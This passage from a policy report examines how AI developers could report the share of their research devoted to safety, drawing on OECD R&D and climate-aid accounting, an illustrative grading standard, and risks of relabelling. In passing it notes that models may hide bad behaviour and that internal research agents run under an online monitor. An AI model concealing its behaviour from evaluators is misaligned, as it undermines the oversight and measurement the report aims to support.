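| OpenAI | $7.5 million, announced in February 2026 | Independent research through the Alignment Project, which AISI runs |
| OpenAI | $2 million | Independent research on AI and mental health |
| Google DeepMind | $5 million to $15 million a year | Outside research on subjects such as interpretability, oversight and dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the 12 months from March 2026 | The first part of its $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience |

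The figure for Google DeepMind comes from a separate directory of grants, not the company's survey answers. The largest sum is the hardest to interpret because the foundation said that AI resilience would be a core focus of the first $1 billion, but the Index doesn't show how the money is split between resilience and health. The foundation's resilience work includes industry standards and independent testing as well as basic safety research.

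All four figures cover money for people outside the companies. None includes the work that the companies' own staff do on company computers, which is probably most of the effort a safety share should measure. The Future of Life Institute also can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official statements are true.

### What the law requires

None of the main new laws on advanced AI seems to require developers to report how much safety research they do. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish information about new models, and report serious incidents. It does not require them to report how much money, staff or computing power they devote to safety research. New York's RAISE Act also covers safety plans and incidents and has no such requirement.

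The 2026 Index also provides some evidence about Illinois' SB 315, though only indirect evidence, because it isn't a full legal analysis. For each indicator, its grading sheets list any provision of these three state laws or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that the institute thought applied. The sheet on technical safety research lists no matching provision.

The EU's code comes closest to a rule on resources. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits a signatory's management to overseeing whether the people responsible for serious risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't set a minimum or ask companies to publish the amounts.

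This commitment also covers different people from those a safety share would count. Someone who monitors a released model for misuse may be responsible for serious risks without doing any research, while a researcher who studies how models develop goals may have no formal responsibility for any product. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the rules, could ask a signatory how it allocates these resources, but the public might not see the answer.

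## Designing a common accounting standard for developers

Nobody seems to have published a common method for AI developers to report how much safety research they do. Under the closest proposals, developers would either report a number without a definition of safety research or follow reporting rules for something else.

### Proposals that come close

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government make leading developers devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, starting at about 5% and possibly rising to 25%. The group expects most research to mix safety with capabilities and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two.

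Its rule therefore relies on publication. A developer could count only compute that it gave to safety non-profits or used for work whose results it published, usually with the code. If it used the counted compute to build a better model, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Outside auditors would mainly check that the work was public.

Counting only published work avoids the problem of definition, but it is a poor way to measure total effort. A developer that spent 10% of its compute on safety and published half of that work would report 5%. The AI Futures Project also accepts that companies may keep their best algorithms out of experiments they have to publish, which could make the research less useful.

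*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI systems are taking over AI research and with what effects. Two of them are the number of researchers in each team and the compute used for each activity, such as training, experiments and serving customers. Safety isn't a separate compute category and cuts across several of those listed. IFP, a think tank in Washington, asks developers to publish a similar breakdown, also without a line for safety, but opposes requiring this by law. It wants CAISI to write guidelines on dividing resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Checking whether a company followed such guidelines would require rules for sorting its projects.

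Other standards cover related subjects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out how developers should report tests of chemical and biological risk, and includes a three-page template and model answers. IAPS has proposed a common format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers the cost and compute figures that regulators use as thresholds, and warns that it is unclear which activities to count without a standard method.

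### How statisticians define research

Governments faced a similar problem with research in general. In June 1963 the OECD met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how countries should measure research and development (R&D). Their guidelines became the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, now in its seventh edition. The OECD still bases its R&D statistics on the manual, according to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*.

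OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) requires R&D to meet five criteria. The work has to be:

- novel, so that it aims at new findings;
- creative, so that it goes beyond routine changes;
- uncertain in its outcome;
- systematic, with a plan and records;
- transferable or reproducible, so that other people could use or repeat the results.

The manual also has rules for borderline work. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019), which reproduces one of them, warns against confusing experimental development with product development. Product development is the whole process of bringing something new to market, and only part of it is R&D. When a car maker tests whether a technology will work in a new model, it is generating new knowledge. Once the tests no longer meet the five criteria, the R&D is over, even if the car is years from going on sale.

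The same rule would help an AI developer. Testing whether a filter trained on English messages also catches requests for bomb-making instructions in Swahili is research, because the outcome is uncertain. Running the finished filter on every customer's messages is not research, although it may prevent more harm.

The manual also measures staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. It separates research an organisation does itself from research it pays others to do, so the funder and the laboratory do not both count the same grant.

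But the five criteria can't distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because a project to make a model better at chess can meet all five.

### Grading projects by their purpose

Another set of OECD rules, the Rio markers, does grade purpose. Donor countries use the markers to show which of their aid projects serve international environmental agreements, including the one on climate change. Each project that a donor screens gets one of three grades:

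- **Principal:** The environmental aim is fundamental to the project. The donor would not have funded it, or would not have designed it that way, without that aim.
- **Significant:** The project has other main purposes, but the donor adjusted it to serve the environmental aim.
- **Not targeted:** The donor checked the project and found no such aim.

A sea wall against rising tides would count as "principal" for climate adaptation. A new school would count as "significant" if the donor moved it to higher ground because of expected floods. Asking what the donor would otherwise have done is a counterfactual test, which is more precise than asking whether a project is "about" the climate.

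The markers apply to a whole project and don't show how much of its money serves the aim. Donors that need a total therefore choose what percentage to count. The European Commission counts 40% of a project marked "significant", so a $100 million school programme with that mark adds $40 million to its climate total. A donor that counted the full amount would report $100 million for the same programme.

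Donors also grade their own projects, and outside checks have found them too generous. Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, compared donors' climate labels with project descriptions and found widespread over-coding, which they linked partly to domestic politics. *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021), by the aid charity CARE, re-examined 112 projects that made up 13% of reported global adaptation finance from 2013 to 2017, and concluded that donors had over-reported the money by 42%. CARE campaigns for more adaptation finance, so it had a reason to look for overstatement, but the result is too large to dismiss. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and generous labels were an easy way to get closer to that target.

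### An illustrative standard

The draft below combines parts of both systems. It is only an illustration, and nobody has adopted or tested it.

1. **Research only.** Work has to meet the Frascati criteria. Developers report routine safety work, such as running filters and monitoring users, on a separate line.
2. **A listed core.** The core covers work to stop general-purpose AI from behaving in ways its developer doesn't want. The list names deception, resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and control of agents, training models to avoid harmful behaviour, and interpretability for any of these purposes. It is close to the common core that emerged from the ten invented projects.
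3. **Separate outer categories.** Developers report six other kinds of work without adding them to the core: tests of dangerous abilities; bias and other harms to people; reliability of general-purpose models; safety of narrow systems; law and policy; and societal resilience.
4. **Graded markers.** Each project, or each part that the company can cost separately, is "principal", "significant" or "not an aim". The question is whether the company would have done the work, or designed it the same way, without the aim of preventing harm. No percentage converts a significant project into a smaller principal one.
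5. **A fixed denominator.** The total is all the developer's R&D in the year, including safety research and the training of new models. It leaves out serving customers.
6. **One unit for each resource.** People are full-time researcher-years, money is dollars spent, and compute is chip-hours converted to one standard chip. Developers publish three shares and never average them.
7. **Published examples.** A public list gives the grade for difficult cases, with reasons.
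8. **Outside sampling.** Independent assessors regrade a random sample of projects each year and publish the error rate.

The core is deliberately small. Tests of whether a model could help make weapons are outside it only because not all five definitions include them, and most readers would probably add them back. A larger core would give developers a more flattering headline figure, but more people would dispute it.

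### One mixed project, step by step

The invented developer's mixed training project, which uses people's ratings to make a chatbot both more helpful and less harmful, is a hard case for these rules. Suppose it took 25 researcher-years, five of which were spent applying the finished method to new releases. That work is routine, so it is excluded, leaving 20 researcher-years.

The team can calculate the cost of three parts of the project separately. The collection of dangerous requests and good refusals is principal because the company would not have paid for it without a safety aim. The main training is significant because the company would have done it anyway but redesigned it to reduce harm. The third part, collecting ratings of writing style, had no safety aim.

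Suppose the developer's R&D for the year comes to 1,000 researcher-years, 50 million chip-hours and $1 billion.

| Part of the project | Grade | People | Compute | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests and refusals | Principal | 6 researcher-years (0.6%) | 50,000 chip-hours (0.1%) | $5 million (0.5%) |
| Main training | Significant | 10 researcher-years (1.0%) | 400,000 chip-hours (0.8%) | $13 million (1.3%) |
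| Ratings of style | Not an aim | 4 researcher-years | 50,000 chip-hours | $2 million |

Under a yes-or-no rule, the company would have counted either 2% of its researchers or none. Here it reports 0.6% as principal and 1.0% as significant. The compute figures differ from the staff figures because the shared training uses most of the chips.

The next table extends the exercise to all ten projects. The other nine count as principal, except the one on factual errors, which the company would have run anyway to satisfy customers.

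| Category | Principal, researcher-years | Significant, researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 66 | 10 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 20 | 0 |
| Bias and other harms to people | 20 | 0 |
| Reliability of general-purpose models | 0 | 20 |
| Safety of narrow systems | 20 | 0 |
| Law and policy | 20 | 0 |
| Societal resilience | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **166** | **30** |

The developer's safety share could still be as low as 6.6% or as high as 19.6%, nearly the same range as before, but readers now know what produces each figure. Someone who accepts the frontier definition in *Whose Safety?* can add tests of dangerous abilities to the core and get 8.6% to 9.6%. If a rival reports 12%, readers can see whether it does more work on control or has a higher figure only because it included its lawyers.

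### Whether a developer can sort its own research

A large developer runs thousands of experiments, so the draft would be useless if nobody could label them at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype released in September 2026, suggests that such labelling is possible. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the index with three measurements meant to communicate the pace of AI development.

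Anthropic's index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, an AI system does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and found that its Claude models had reached AL4 for 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

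So a developer can sort untidy records of its own work on a graded scale and publish the result within weeks. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company has a commercial interest in how capable they look. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself mentions both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

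The scale also measures who did the work, which may be easier to judge from records than why the company wanted it. In the tests of the motivation gate, language models agreed much less about purpose than about subject.

Anthropic also published a partial measure of how much of its AI R&D goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for the part of that R&D driven by AI systems. According to Business Today, Anthropic calls both figures conservative estimates and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on expertise than on compute.

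### Relabelling

Companies have a reason to inflate any figure that people admire. Climate aid and company research figures have both been inflated. China once gave large tax cuts to firms whose R&D spending passed a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the R&D that firms reported. Requiring developers to spend a set share on safety would create almost the same temptation.

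The main defence against mislabelling is to have outside assessors check a sample of labels. If they check 200 of a developer's safety labels at random and reject 30, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a likely range of roughly 10% to 20%. When the projects are about the same size, a reported safety share of 6.6% should then be nearer 5.6%. When sizes differ, assessors would have to check the largest projects more often, because one mislabelled training run could outweigh a hundred small studies.

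Teams could also record their answer to the counterfactual question before a project starts. This wouldn't stop a company determined to misclassify its work, but an auditor could compare the dated answer with the budget request, where managers usually claim that a product feature has commercial value.

Assessors will sometimes disagree with a company's honest labels, so the standard shouldn't treat every difference as cheating. ETO's labels, for instance, matched those of other researchers only 75% of the time. Two assessors should grade each sampled project independently, and the rate at which they disagree with each other should appear beside the company's error rate.

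### Trade secrets and competition law

Chan and colleagues consider the breakdown of compute highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They rate headcount as moderately to highly sensitive, although outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn. Many leading developers had already stopped disclosing the compute behind their training runs in 2024.

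Publishing shares without totals, as the draft does for compute, would protect some of this information, but an auditor would still need the totals to check the shares. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates need several participants, because if only two companies take part, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

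Aggregates would also hide the companies that people most want to know about. If five developers have equal compute, and four use 10% of it for safety while the fifth uses none, the industry average is still 8%. IFP thinks the commercial concerns are manageable and that the public interest in company-level information outweighs them. That argument is stronger for disclosing a single annual percentage than for disclosing a detailed breakdown of how a company trains its models.

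Rivals that write a standard together may also worry about competition law. Agreeing on what counts as safety research is much less risky than agreeing on how much to do, because a shared minimum could look like a deal to hold back new products. An independent body could run the standard, let any developer join, and collect each developer's figures without showing them to the others. In the United States, a 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that notify the authorities, but it mostly protects those bodies and not the companies that take part. If politicians want a minimum share, it would be safer for the government to set it.

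### Shared compute and joint results

Safety researchers often use the same chips as everyone else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. A count of chips assigned to the safety team would therefore be a poor measure of the compute used for safety research.

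The standard would work better if it counted jobs rather than chips. Chan and colleagues expect that developers already track compute closely to control costs, and suggest that software could tag each job on a cluster by its use. Each job could carry a project code, and the project's grade would then apply to the job's chip-hours.

Compute used to train the model that a safety team studies and compute used for monitoring need their own rules. If a developer spends $500 million on a new flagship model and the safety team tests it for $2 million, only the $2 million counts as safety spending, since the company would have built the model anyway. For monitoring, Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's internal research agents passes through an online monitor, and that this and other checks analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. This protection is valuable and probably expensive,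 but once the monitor works, running it produces little new knowledge, so under the draft developers would report it as routine safety work.

Joint results are harder to account for because metering cannot divide one discovery between safety and capability. In Gan's economic model, a regulator divides a developer's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In most of the cases he tests, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has only a small downside. The exception is safety work that also advances capability, which changes the size of that downside.

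The AI Futures Project makes a rough allowance for safety research that also improves capabilities. In one example, a developer spends 25% of its compute on published safety research and 5% on capabilities, and the safety work boosts capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them would. The example assumes the size of this boost rather than measuring it. An auditor with access to the models could estimate the boost for a few large projects after they finish, and the developer could publish the estimates beside its grades. Subtracting the estimated boost from the safety total would be a mistake, since a successful project would then appear to have involved less work than a useless one.

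### Definitions that change

AI research changes quickly, and a list of safety topics written in 2023 might not have mentioned monitoring a model's written reasoning. But if the list changes every year, growth is impossible to measure. The Frascati Manual is an encouraging precedent because its basic definitions have lasted more than five decades, and the OECD describes those in the seventh edition as essentially unchanged. The definitions are general enough to cover new technologies, while the examples around them can change.

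A safety standard could revise its examples every year and its core list of subjects only every three years. Suppose a developer reports 80 researcher-years under the old list, and the new list adds a subject on which 15 people already work. In the year of the change, the developer would report both 80 and 95 so that readers don't mistake the extra 15 for growth.

### Research by AI agents

Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Headcount is a poor measure of the work done at a laboratory like that. For example, a developer might have 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety. If each safety researcher directs ten agents and every other researcher directs 40, safety has 10% of the researchers but only about 3% of the agents.

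Such a gap could easily develop. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up with AI because progress in safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide bad behaviour. In Anthropic's figures for one week in July, safety had a larger share of AI-driven R&D than of R&D as a whole. This suggests the opposite, but one week at one company is too little evidence to be sure.

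The draft already asks for compute and money as well as people, and developers could add a line for the compute that research agents use. Chan and colleagues also propose the capital share of R&D:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending

If a developer spends $600 million of its $1 billion R&D budget on compute this year and $1.5 billion of $2 billion next year, the capital share rises from 60% to 75%. Developers could publish this share separately for safety research and for other research. A much faster rise outside safety would suggest that safety research was being automated more slowly, although a larger training run or higher chip prices could also cause it.

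Headcount is still useful, because people have to check what the agents do. A company could keep its safety share of compute constant while cutting its safety staff from 100 to ten, and readers ought to know about the cut.

### The case against any standard

Some people would rather have no number than one that developers can treat as a target. Staff who have to reach a target will look for the easiest work that counts toward it. If the target is in compute, a safety team can rerun large experiments that teach it nothing new. If it is in people, a company can hire 50 junior staff to write tests that no one uses. Research that needs a few experts and little equipment, such as a proof about when a system will allow itself to be switched off, adds almost nothing to either figure. Companies could also treat the usual share as a maximum. If most developers report devoting 8% of their resources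 to safety, a company at 15% has a new argument for cutting back.

A steady or rising share isn't always a good sign either. In Gan's model, a developer should concentrate safety compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. Safety compute then falls relative to the compute that serves customers, so a company that followed this plan would look worse every year in a ranking by safety share.

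The AI Futures Project considers compute shares an imperfect proxy and would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, with a legal limit of perhaps 1% a month. Such a limit would reward successful safety work without requiring a definition of safety research. But it would depend on subjective estimates of the risk of events that have never happened, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. A count of researchers is less relevant to danger but much easier to check.

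At the main budget in Gan's model, moving compute early from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. But if the amount of safety research matters even a fraction as much as they suggest, governments should want to know how much there is.

Most of these objections apply to targets and rankings more than to measurement. Climate aid was over-coded under a public spending promise, and the relabelling in China happened at a threshold for tax cuts. A safety standard with no minimum and no prize would give companies less reason to cheat, though public relations would still be one. It could start with a few volunteers, private results and two rounds of outside sampling. If independent assessors still disagreed on a third of the grades after that, the developers should not publish the shares.
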